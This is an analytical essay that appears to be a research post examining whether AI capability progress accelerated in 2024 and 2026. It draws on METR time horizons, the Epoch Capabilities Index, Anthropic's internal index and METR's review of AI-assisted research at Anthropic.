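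A harder objection to rule out is that long tasks may separate models more sharply than short ones. Suppose a long task has 20 steps that must all succeed. If a model's reliability on each step rises from 95 to 98 percent, its score on single-step tasks rises by 3 points, while its score on the long task rises from 36 to 67 percent. The gain on the long task is also larger in log-odds, at 1.3 compared with 0.9. Steady improvement in reliability could then look like a speed-up as models move from short tasks to long ones.

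Kwa and colleagues found faster growth when they left out their short tasks, which is consistent with this but also with real acceleration. To test the idea, researchers would have to give each task its own slope. METR listed that as a reasonable change but left it out of its March analysis because it would have meant rebuilding the model. Nguyen and Fithian also gave all tasks the same slope.

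## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the break in 2024

METR puts models from every year on one scale by giving them the same set of tasks. Epoch AI instead combines existing benchmark scores into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index covers many more tests, but Nguyen and Fithian note that it is harder to interpret. An index score of 150 means nothing by itself, whereas most people have some idea what a two-hour task is.

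Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests in the current index, including SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld and Terminal-Bench 2.0. The index ranks 264 models, and much of the evidence that AI progress sped up in 2024 comes from it.

### Joining tests that different models took

The index uses item response theory, which examiners developed to compare students who sat different exams. It gives each student an ability score and each question a difficulty and a slope. The slope measures how sharply the question separates students just below its difficulty from those just above it. A computer then searches for the values that best reproduce the actual answers.

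In the index, models are like students taking a test in which each benchmark is one long question. Ho and colleagues use an S-curve to relate a model's ability to its score. Suppose model A was tested only on an old benchmark, model C only on a new one, and model B on both.

| Model | Score on old benchmark | Score on new benchmark | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | – | 0 |
| B | 88% | 12% | 2 |
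| C | – | 50% | 4 |

If the old benchmark's difficulty is set at 0 and both slopes are 1, A's score of 50 percent gives it an ability of 0. B's 88 percent means log-odds of 2, so its ability is 2. On the new benchmark, B's 12 percent means log-odds of −2, which puts that benchmark's difficulty two units above B's ability, at 4. C scored 50 percent there, so its ability is 4. The calculation therefore shows equal progress from A to B and from B to C, even though A and C share no benchmark.

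The new benchmark's launch score no longer affects the estimated abilities. If its builders had made it one unit harder, B would have scored 5 percent and C 27 percent, but the estimates would be the same.

However, the estimate for C depends entirely on B. If a better harness had raised B's score on the new benchmark from 12 to 27 percent, the benchmark's difficulty would be estimated at 3 instead of 4. C's ability would also be estimated at 3, and progress after B would appear to have halved. Doubling the new benchmark's slope would have the same effect, and estimating that slope requires a second model scored on both benchmarks. If model D scores 95 percent on the old benchmark and 27 percent on the new, it is one log-odds unit above B on each, so the slopes are equal. If D instead scores 50 percent on the new benchmark, it is two units above B there, so the new benchmark is twice as steep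 as the old.

Slopes vary a good deal between benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with the puzzle test ARC-AGI. They have the same estimated difficulty, but a model must gain about 35 index points to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML and only about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI. Steady progress would therefore look almost three times as fast on ARC-AGI.

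Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no upper limit. Epoch AI does not use release dates in the calculation, so the index does not assume that progress is steady or accelerating. The calculation also adjusts for guessing and for known errors in the tests. For example, Epoch AI found faults in 43 percent of the questions in the first version of FrontierMath's main set, so the index counts a raw score of 57 percent as 100 percent and a raw score of 40 percent as 70 percent.

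### A trial on simulated progress

Ho and colleagues developed the method behind the index with funding from Google DeepMind. To test whether it could detect a speed-up, they simulated models whose ability grew at 0.55 units a year and then twice as fast from a chosen date, while new benchmarks kept getting harder at the old rate. They scored each simulated model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and estimated its ability from the scores alone. They then fitted a line with one bend to the estimates for the best models and compared its slope before and after the bend.

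With moderate noise in the data, the method detected the doubling within two to three months. Raising the noise from half that level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long on average.

The method also reported an acceleration in an average of 38 percent of simulations where progress was steady, with rates from 14 to 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a report of one would multiply the odds that it had occurred by only about 2.6, raising a prior probability of 50 percent to about 72 percent. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag periods for closer study.

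The simulation was also easier than reality because its models took tests at random, including some from much earlier or later years. Real models mostly take tests from their own time, so fewer of them link tests from distant years.

On real scores from 2023 onwards, the best fit had a bend in April 2024. Ability grew by 0.35 units a year before then and by 0.69 after. The second rate was 1.95 times the first, just short of the twofold threshold that Ho and colleagues used to declare an acceleration. Under the paper's formula for converting ability to METR's time horizon, the horizon's doubling time would have fallen from about 6.4 months to 3.3.

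### The 90 percent speed-up

Epoch AI then applied the approach to a longer period, from December 2021 to December 2025. Of the 149 models in the data, 17 set a new high score on the index. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines that had to meet at a breakpoint, tried 5,000 possible dates and kept the one with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards, an increase of 85 percent that Epoch AI rounds to 90.

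A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared the two using AIC and BIC, standard measures that penalise extra complexity. The bent line scored better on both. When Epoch AI resampled the 17 records at random 2,000 times, with some repeated and others left out, the bent line scored better about 90 percent of the time on AIC and 80 percent on BIC.

The size and date of the change are much less certain. The 90 percent interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the interval for its date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI also did not compare the bent line with a smooth curve that steepens gradually, though it acknowledges elsewhere that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single breakpoint implies.

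Only six of the 17 record-setters came out before the estimated break, and their scores are very uncertain.

| Model | Released | Index score | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | December 2021 | 104 | 82–110 |
| GLaM | December 2021 | 109 | 89–116 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | January 2022 | 110 | 94–127 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 119 | 104–122 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 | 115–133 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 127 | 118–131 |

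A straight line through these six scores rises by about 9 points a year. If every true score were at the bottom of its range, the line would rise by about 14 points a year, and most of the later acceleration would disappear. That is an extreme case, but the ranges for the oldest models mostly extend further down than up, so the index is more likely to understate early progress than overstate it.

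Epoch AI says its conclusions do not change substantially without the pre-2023 models. But excluding those models leaves only three records before the break: a LLaMA model from February 2023, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's April 2026 study of four measures, which found a speed-up in three of them, was a more demanding test. It compared eight types of trend by how well each predicted scores that were not used to fit it.

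| Measure | Source of the data | First predictions made from | Speed-up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Current index plus a score for GPT-3.5 | June 2024 | Yes |
| METR's time horizon | Logarithm of the 50 percent horizon, version 1.1 | January 2024 | Yes |
| Mathematics index | Individual questions from several mathematics tests | September 2024 | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Individual attempts at WeirdML V2 problems | January 2025 | No |

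The eight candidates ranged from constant progress to growth that becomes infinite at a finite date.

| Curve | How the rate of progress changes |
|---|---|
| Straight line | It stays the same |
| Reasoning split | Reasoning models and other models each have their own straight line |
| Piecewise line | It stays the same or changes once, whichever BIC prefers |
| Log-augmented line | It rises, but by less and less |
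| Quadratic | It rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | It rises as a power of the time elapsed |
| Exponential | It multiplies by a fixed factor each year |
| Hyperbolic | It becomes infinite at a particular date |

For each measure, Epoch AI fitted the curves to the early data, predicted what came next, added one more observation and repeated. It scored the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months. It then dropped individual models or blocks of days to see whether the ranking of the curves depended on a few observations.

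The reasoning split predicted best across the three measures that sped up. It showed both faster growth among reasoning models and a one-time jump when they arrived. Several other accelerating curves also predicted well, so the study supports a speed-up but cannot establish its exact size or shape.

Testing a curve on unseen scores guards against overfitting better than checking how closely it fits old ones. But the test doesn't fully protect against overfitting in the separate curve for reasoning models, because Epoch AI chose that curve with hindsight. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have drawn it, because OpenAI had not yet released a reasoning model.

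The three positive results also rely on overlapping benchmarks. The mathematics index draws on FrontierMath, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, which are also part of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The current list of benchmarks in that index includes METR's time horizons. The agreement between the three measures is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they used separate tests.

### Correcting for more frequent releases

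Models now set records much more often. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, while no later model had led for much more than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and July 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks.

A line fitted only to record-setting models gives each model equal weight, so years with more of them have more influence on the fit. In the longer data series, six such models cover the 28 months before the break and 11 cover the 20 months after it. More frequent releases also shorten the delay between a laboratory developing a capability and that capability appearing in the public data.

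Daily interpolation, which fills each gap between records with a straight line of daily values, reduces both effects. Suppose one record is 126 and the next, a year later, is 138. A chart of records would be flat for a year and then jump by 12 points, whereas the interpolated series would rise by one point a month. The interpolated series would look the same if developers had released a model every month, each one point better than the last.

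Interpolation adds no new measurements, and values on neighbouring days are almost identical, so Epoch AI tested the stability of the results by removing whole blocks of days, each a tenth of the series. Interpolation also assumes that hidden progress between releases was steady, which nobody outside the laboratories can confirm. But the acceleration appears with or without interpolation, so more frequent releases are unlikely to explain it.

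### The exception: WeirdML V2

The trend on WeirdML V2 may be steady because the test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on such restricted conditions. If so, the steady trend is evidence that the speed-up was limited to the kinds of work developers trained their models to do.

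WeirdML's shallow slope lets it cover a wide range of ability, so a trend measured on it depends less on connecting different benchmarks.

But a real change of pace could easily have gone unnoticed, because the record from before reasoning models is short and Epoch AI began its predictions in January 2025, four months after the first of those models came out.

### Fourteen points a year against six

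In September 2026 Epoch AI updated the comparison and found that the best reasoning models had improved by 14 points a year since September 2024. The best models without reasoning had improved by 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. According to Epoch AI, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched. By that conversion, the horizon would double every 10 months at the slower pace and about every 4 months at the faster one.

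The figure of 6 points depends heavily on the first model in the series, GPT-4, which was unusually far ahead of its rivals. A line that starts from such a model tends to look shallow. The record rose by only 0.3 points from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus, almost a year later. Over about the next year, from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, the best score without reasoning rose by 11 points, almost as fast as reasoning models improved later. The 6-point average combines both periods.

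Uncertainty in the scores also makes this comparison less reliable. GPT-4's 90 percent interval runs from 121 to 130 and Claude 3 Opus's from 122 to 129, so there may have been moderate progress during the year that appears flat.

The trend for reasoning models has been close to a straight line since it began. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra an index score of 166, and Epoch AI's extended line reaches 166 in late September 2026. These scores fit a higher but constant rate of progress after 2024 better than a rate that keeps rising.

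Some researchers expected the gains from reasoning to run out. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons, and their curve rose fastest in June 2025. An S-curve is halfway to its ceiling when it rises fastest, and the best horizons in June were just under two hours, so the ceiling would be less than four hours. Claude Opus 4.5 passed four hours in November 2025, and a year later the longest horizons had reached about a working week.

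The same paper also proposes that ability is the product of two S-curves, one for the underlying model and one for reasoning, so a new technique can sustain overall growth after an older one levels off. In the fitted version, growth from the underlying model began to slow in November 2024, and growth from reasoning would begin to slow in June 2026. The idea remains plausible even though the simpler curve failed, because a period of fast growth may come from one technique and end when that technique is exhausted.

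### Why the break comes before reasoning models

The estimated break of 8 April 2024 came five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September. Even the latest date in the uncertainty range, 19 August, is before that release. If reasoning models caused the acceleration, the estimated break looks too early.

Epoch AI's fitting method explains at least part of the mismatch. It required the two lines to meet, so the fitted trend could change slope but not jump. In the September 2026 data, the trend for reasoning models starts almost 5 points above the trend for other models. A line that cannot jump has to steepen early to reach the higher level.

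The size of this effect can be worked out from the two published trends. The faster reasoning line, extended backwards, meets the slower line in early February 2024. If scores had followed the slower line until September and the faster one afterwards, a connected pair of lines would probably bend between February and September, and April is well within that period. Resampling the data does not account for this error, because Epoch AI fitted connected lines to every sample.

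Epoch AI fitted the same kind of bent line to METR's time horizons and found a later break, in October 2024, just after the first reasoning models came out. Growth was 40 percent faster after the break. Ho and colleagues also found that a straight line fitted to frontier scores up to September 2024 slightly underestimated the following year's progress, and that every model that set a record after that date was a reasoning model.

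Still, reasoning models cannot account for the 11-point gain that models without reasoning made between February 2024 and February 2025. Epoch AI notes that, within a few months, developers made heavier use of reinforcement learning late in training, gave models more computing power to answer each question and taught them to write out their reasoning. The heavier use of reinforcement learning could also have improved models without reasoning. Alternatively, progress may have returned to its ordinary pace after an unusually quiet year, in which case part of the apparent acceleration comes from GPT-4's early lead.

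The evidence suggests that AI progress sped up at some point in 2024, with a clear jump when reasoning models arrived, but it is too weak to identify the month or a single cause.

### What still affects the index

The index removes two of the main distortions in ordinary benchmark charts, where progress looks slow when scores are near zero or 100 percent and a hard new test looks like a setback. It treats OSWorld and OSWorld 2.0, for instance, as separate benchmarks with their own difficulties, so lower scores on the newer version do not pull the trend down.

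The index still depends on which benchmarks exist. Ho and colleagues repeated their calculation 100 times, leaving out a random subset of the benchmarks each time. The yearly gain was usually between 0.43 and 0.64 units, close to the original 0.55. This shows that no small group of tests determines the overall rate, but they did not report whether the 2024 break was equally stable.

The Epoch Capabilities Index's set of benchmarks changed at almost the same time as the break. It includes 22 benchmarks from April 2024 or later and none from the four months before. It would therefore be worth checking whether the calculation made the newer benchmarks' slopes too shallow, which would exaggerate later gains and could create a false break at the changeover. METR's time horizons rely on one set of tasks and also show a speed-up, so this error is less likely to be the whole explanation.

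Harnesses and settings still differ. The index uses each model's highest score on each benchmark across settings such as reasoning effort, so a model tested at five settings has more chances of a lucky result than one tested once. If newer models usually have more settings, this will slightly exaggerate progress.

Developers may also train towards the benchmarks on which they plan to report scores. Ho and colleagues estimated models' ability twice, once from benchmarks that leading developers had reported and once from benchmarks they had not. The estimates from reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, equivalent to between two and three months of progress at the usual rate, but chance could explain the difference. The comparison used only 19 benchmarks, however, and tested whether scores were too high rather than whether they rose too fast.

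Epoch AI recalculates the whole scale each time it adds new results, so old scores can change. The shifts are usually small, but analysts should measure a trend using scores from a single version of the index. Otherwise, they could mistake a recalculation for progress.

A single score also hides differences between subjects. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, but 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 167. At 14 points a year, the six-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two subject scores equals about five months of progress. An index with more mathematics tests would therefore rank the models differently and could show a different growth rate.

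Epoch AI cautions that AI progress may not have sped up as much outside programming and mathematics. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

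## Anthropic's index and the reported acceleration of 2026

Epoch AI builds its index mostly from public benchmarks. In April 2026, Anthropic began publishing results from its own version, the Anthropic ECI or AECI, which relies mostly on private ones. The company reported that the AECI trend had steepened with Claude Mythos Preview. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had been rising almost twice as fast since October 2025 as before.

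### An index built on private tests

Anthropic introduced the AECI in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic used Epoch AI's method, based on item response theory, to combine the scores of about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models came from Epoch AI's data, but most of the benchmarks were internal. Only a few benchmarks and models connect the two sets, so AECI scores are not comparable with scores on the public index.

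To look for a speed-up, Anthropic kept only each model's best setting and left out models that had not set a company record. It then fitted one line up to a chosen model and another after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It did this with each of the three models before Mythos as the breakpoint.

| Breakpoint | Points per year before | Points per year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
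| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The higher ratio depends on a single interval of 61 days, between Opus 4.6 and Mythos.

Mythos's own score was also uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. It scored so close to the maximum on them that a few faulty tasks or lucky runs could change its estimated ability a lot.

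Anthropic said its greatest uncertainty was the selection of benchmarks, since a different reasonable set could make Mythos look stronger or weaker. It calculated error bars by repeating the analysis 100 times, each time with a random 80 percent of the benchmarks. The error bars show how much the result depends on particular tests within Anthropic's collection, but not how it would change with a different collection. If Anthropic tracks an unusually large number of coding tests, for example, nearly all of the 100 random samples will lean towards coding too.

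### How one high score bends a trend

The last point on a chart strongly influences any line fitted to the last few points. Suppose a developer releases a model every three months and true ability grows by 16 points a year, or 4 points per release. Every model's score matches its true ability except the latest, which scores 4 points too high by luck. An analyst fits a line to the models from the breakpoint onward.

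| Breakpoint | Apparent rate afterwards | Ratio to the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| One model before the latest | 32 points a year | 2.0 |
| Two models before | 22 points a year | 1.4 |
| Three models before | 19 points a year | 1.2 |

If the analyst picks the latest breakpoint, progress appears twice as fast after it as before it, and this ratio shrinks as the breakpoint moves earlier. Anthropic's ratios show the same pattern, although a real, recent speed-up would also produce it.

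The next releases can show whether a high score reflects luck or real acceleration. In the example, the next model is back on the true trend and only equals the lucky score. Since it sets no record, the analyst leaves it out and the ratio stays at 2.0. The model after that sets a record, and the ratio falls to 1.1. A chart of records therefore keeps a lucky high score and omits the first evidence against it.

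Anthropic also started publishing this ratio with a model it already considered a striking leap. A company that starts measuring its trend just after an unusually good result is more likely to find a bend in it.

### The walk-forward test

Anthropic checked for this problem with what it called a walk-forward analysis. It recalculated the whole index as of each past release date, using only the data available then. This tested whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend when it came out, or whether Mythos was unusual.

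For Claude Opus 4.5, for example, the analyst removes all data from after November 2025, including newer models and benchmarks. The analyst then re-estimates every benchmark's difficulty and every model's ability, fits a line to the earlier record-setters, and measures how far Opus 4.5 is above it. The analyst repeats this for each release and compares how far above the line each model was at release with the result for Mythos.

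Deleting the later models from the finished chart would not recreate the chart as it looked earlier, because the remaining scores also reflect later data. Opus 4.5's present score depends partly on harder tests that appeared after its release, and on how later models did on them. When it came out, there may have been few tests hard enough to estimate its score well, as was true of Mythos in April 2026. If an early estimate was too high, it would have looked like an upward bend in the trend until later data corrected it. Old trends can therefore look steadier now than they did at the time.

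Mythos's lower figure of 1.86 would be unremarkable if the ratios at five earlier releases had been 1.9, 0.7, 2.3, 1.1 and 1.6, but it would stand out if they had all been between 0.8 and 1.2. Anthropic described the test but did not give its results alongside the ratios. It argued that its historical trend was steady enough for a real departure to be detectable, but hindsight can make the trend on a finished chart look steadier than it did at the time.

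Even a clear result would be limited by the small number of models. Only eight models up to Opus 4.6 had set a company record. If the first three are needed to draw a starting trend line, five remain to compare with Mythos. Even if progress were steady and errors were random, Mythos would have a one-in-six chance of showing the largest departure from that line.

### Claude Opus 4.7 and the public index

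Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and scored close to the old trend. The line Anthropic fitted to its records up to Opus 4.6 rises 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above that line, or less than a month ahead of the trend, while Mythos was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos, so it set no record and did not change Anthropic's ratio.

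This result is consistent with the last point being lucky or exceptional, but the two models may have differed greatly in size. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests it was about five times larger. An unusually large model can make progress arrive earlier than it otherwise would. Opus 4.7 was also released too soon to show whether Mythos was helping Anthropic's researchers build better models.

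Outside estimates put Mythos at about 161 on the public index, close to the industry's trend. Epoch AI's trend line rises 14 points a year and reached 166 in late September, so it was at a little over 159 in early April, and Mythos was only about six weeks ahead of it. Todd had heard that even 161 was probably slightly too high, because Anthropic had set the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 when scaling its index.

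The estimate converted Anthropic's own AECI scores to the public scale, as a commenter on Todd's article pointed out, so it was not a second measurement of Mythos. It does not contradict Anthropic's finding, because the two comparisons use different baselines. Mythos was well above Anthropic's earlier trend but close to a trend that other companies had helped set. Todd suggests that Anthropic had been behind on the public index and may simply have caught up.

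The scaling error matters only for comparisons with other companies. Stretching the whole scale by 10 percent makes both of Anthropic's slopes 10 percent steeper and leaves their ratio unchanged.

### METR's estimate in November

METR studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR did not try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on scores Anthropic provided.

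METR estimated that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio was 1.4.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the choice of models. It also leaves out uncertainty about how task difficulty is distributed. Other assumptions about that distribution gave ratios from 1.1, which would mean Anthropic's progress has barely sped up, to 2.9, which would mean its speed has almost tripled. Most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well, but they can stretch or compress the top of the scale, where only recent models score.

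METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The earlier scores of Anthropic's models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the other companies' scores a poor guide to their models' ability.

The ratio also depends on how fast Anthropic was improving before. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR cautioned that comparatively slow earlier growth could have raised its estimate. For example, if scores now rise by 29 points a year, the ratio is 1.9 if they previously rose by 15 points a year, but 1.45 if they rose by 20.

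Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. They based this judgment on the AECI and other evidence, some of which METR could not publish.

METR's result makes luck a less likely explanation for the bend Anthropic reported in April. On METR's chart, scores rise by about 29 points a year after October 2025, close to the 28.8 points a year that Anthropic had found after Opus 4.5. If Mythos's high score had been a fluke, the rate should have fallen back towards the old one as more models appeared, as it does in the worked example, but seven months later it was almost unchanged. The new models were not a fully independent check, because the scores came from the same company and its benchmarks had become more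 saturated.

### A jump or a faster pace

A single permanent jump can also look like faster growth. Suppose scores rise steadily by 13.6 points over a year and also jump by 5.8 points halfway through. A line fitted to evenly spaced scores from that year rises by about 22 points, or 1.6 times the old rate, although the pace is the same before and after the jump. As with the 2024 break, fitting a line that can change slope but not jump cannot distinguish a jump from faster growth.

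Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the results from public models alone could be explained by a one-time jump at Mythos. The unreleased models make that harder to believe because they continue the steeper trend. Adding the latest of them raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published earlier, to 1.9.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, had Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart in several ways. One version combined a jump at Mythos with growth 1.63 times as fast as before, and it matched the data quite well. Another version left Mythos models out and showed recent scores rising by 34.8 points a year. Opus 4.7's return to the old trend in April therefore did not last. dprkay suggests that the later Opus models were partly catching up because Anthropic could train them on Mythos's output. In that case, some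 of their rapid improvement would be temporary.

The unreleased models may also add less information than their number suggests. Two have the same dates as public models and score within 1.7 points of them. dprkay thinks these are different versions of the same underlying models as the public ones. If so, they share strengths and errors with the public models and should not count as fully separate evidence.

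The dates assigned to unreleased models also affect the apparent rate of progress. For a model that Anthropic never released, METR used the day when most employees gained access to it. This is sensible if all models are dated the same way, but if analysts date public models by their release, progress will seem to speed up where the unreleased ones begin. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos available internally on 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement. Moving the last model in a one-year trend six weeks earlier raises the apparent rate by about 13 percent, which would turn a ratio of 1.7 into 1.9.

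### One speed-up per company

In November 2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer's thread begun in 2024, compared each company's trend on the public index. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* had dated an acceleration to 2024, but it appears only in OpenAI's models and not in Anthropic's. OpenAI's faster progress took it past its rivals, so for a while its trend nearly matched the industry's.

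Anthropic's trend steepened in late 2025. Like OpenAI's, its slope roughly doubled and was fairly constant before and after the change. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either company sped up, so it was still slightly faster afterwards and eventually caught up. According to nostalgebraist, each company doubled its pace once, and the two doublings did not combine to make the industry's best score rise four times as fast.

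Suppose company A speeds up from 8 to 16 points a year in 2024, and company B speeds up from 10 to 20 points a year in 2025. B's own ratio is 2.0. But once B takes the lead, the industry record rises by 20 points a year instead of A's 16, a ratio of 1.25. A similar change of leader could explain part of the gap between METR's figures of 1.9 for Anthropic and 1.4 for all developers.

The public record suggests that the industry as a whole did not double its pace again. GPT-6 Astra's score in September 2026 was still on the straight line that reasoning models had followed since 2024. However, Epoch AI's index excludes Anthropic's unreleased models, and Todd's best guess is that it gives less weight to coding agents than the AECI does.

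nostalgebraist asks why anyone should not conclude that both breaks had the same cause: large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later than OpenAI. Many people instead credit Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents that help its researchers. Nobody gave that explanation for OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, when agents were much weaker.

Nostalgebraist accepts that Anthropic roughly doubled its pace and disputes only the cause. He or she also acknowledges that the argument is based on a few noisy scores for each company. Two companies can have similar bends for different reasons, so the resemblance is suggestive but not conclusive.

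### What drove the faster pace

In April, Anthropic credited its gains to human research. It had interviewed the people involved, who said they had made the advances without much help from the AI models available at the time. The company did not publish the details, which it called research-sensitive. It also pointed out that any help Mythos gave researchers could only affect later models, not the trend that led to Mythos.

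METR took a similar view of how the acceleration began. It judged that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80 percent, a figure it called highly uncertain. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

The share of the speed-up caused by AI matters as much as the total. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take METR's estimates to mean that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. That is about the factor AI would contribute if it caused 80 percent of a 90 percent speed-up. If the total speed-up were only 10 percent, the same share would give a factor of 1.08.

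In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues, on her reading of METR's report, that several factors may have started the acceleration but AI is probably the main reason that the faster pace has continued. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report or see the redacted evidence. If nostalgebraist is right, OpenAI's progress after 2024 stayed fast for a long time following a change that owed little to AI assistance, so a lasting speed-up does not by itself show that AI is responsible.

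Another way to judge AI's contribution is to ask how much more productive researchers would have to be to double the pace of progress. Cotra notes that better algorithms and more training compute both improve models. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Algorithmic research needs labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the supply of computing power is fixed, the rate of research grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to be four to nine times as productive.

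Cotra raises this to about ten because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easier ones. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times, which is enough by Cotra's calculation. But in April, when staff reported a speed-up of about four times, Anthropic had calculated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times that, or about forty times, so twelve falls far short. METR gave the polls little weight because people answered quickly and may not know how much AI helps them.

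Outsiders cannot check the stronger evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. METR could reveal where redactions affected its conclusions, but not what was redacted. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks. METR said much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so publishing it might not end the disagreement.

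By Cotra's account, the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy also requires both that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much and that AI be a plausible cause. In the public version of its Risk Report, Anthropic said in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considered it plausible that the company's models had already crossed an early warning threshold by mid-July. A small difference in measurement can therefore matter a good deal for policy. The choice of baseline matters too, because the fastest earlier rate is higher than the average that METR used.

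If AI assistance is the main cause of Anthropic's reported acceleration, other companies with similar tools should also speed up. Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's figures on its own research count against METR's conclusion. OpenAI's researchers had increased their use of AI by about 900 percent since July, and each contributor was producing far more code. But the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped rising, so computing power, rather than coding speed, may now limit OpenAI's research. These figures are only indirect evidence about Anthropic, because the number of experiments does not show how much researchers learn from each one.
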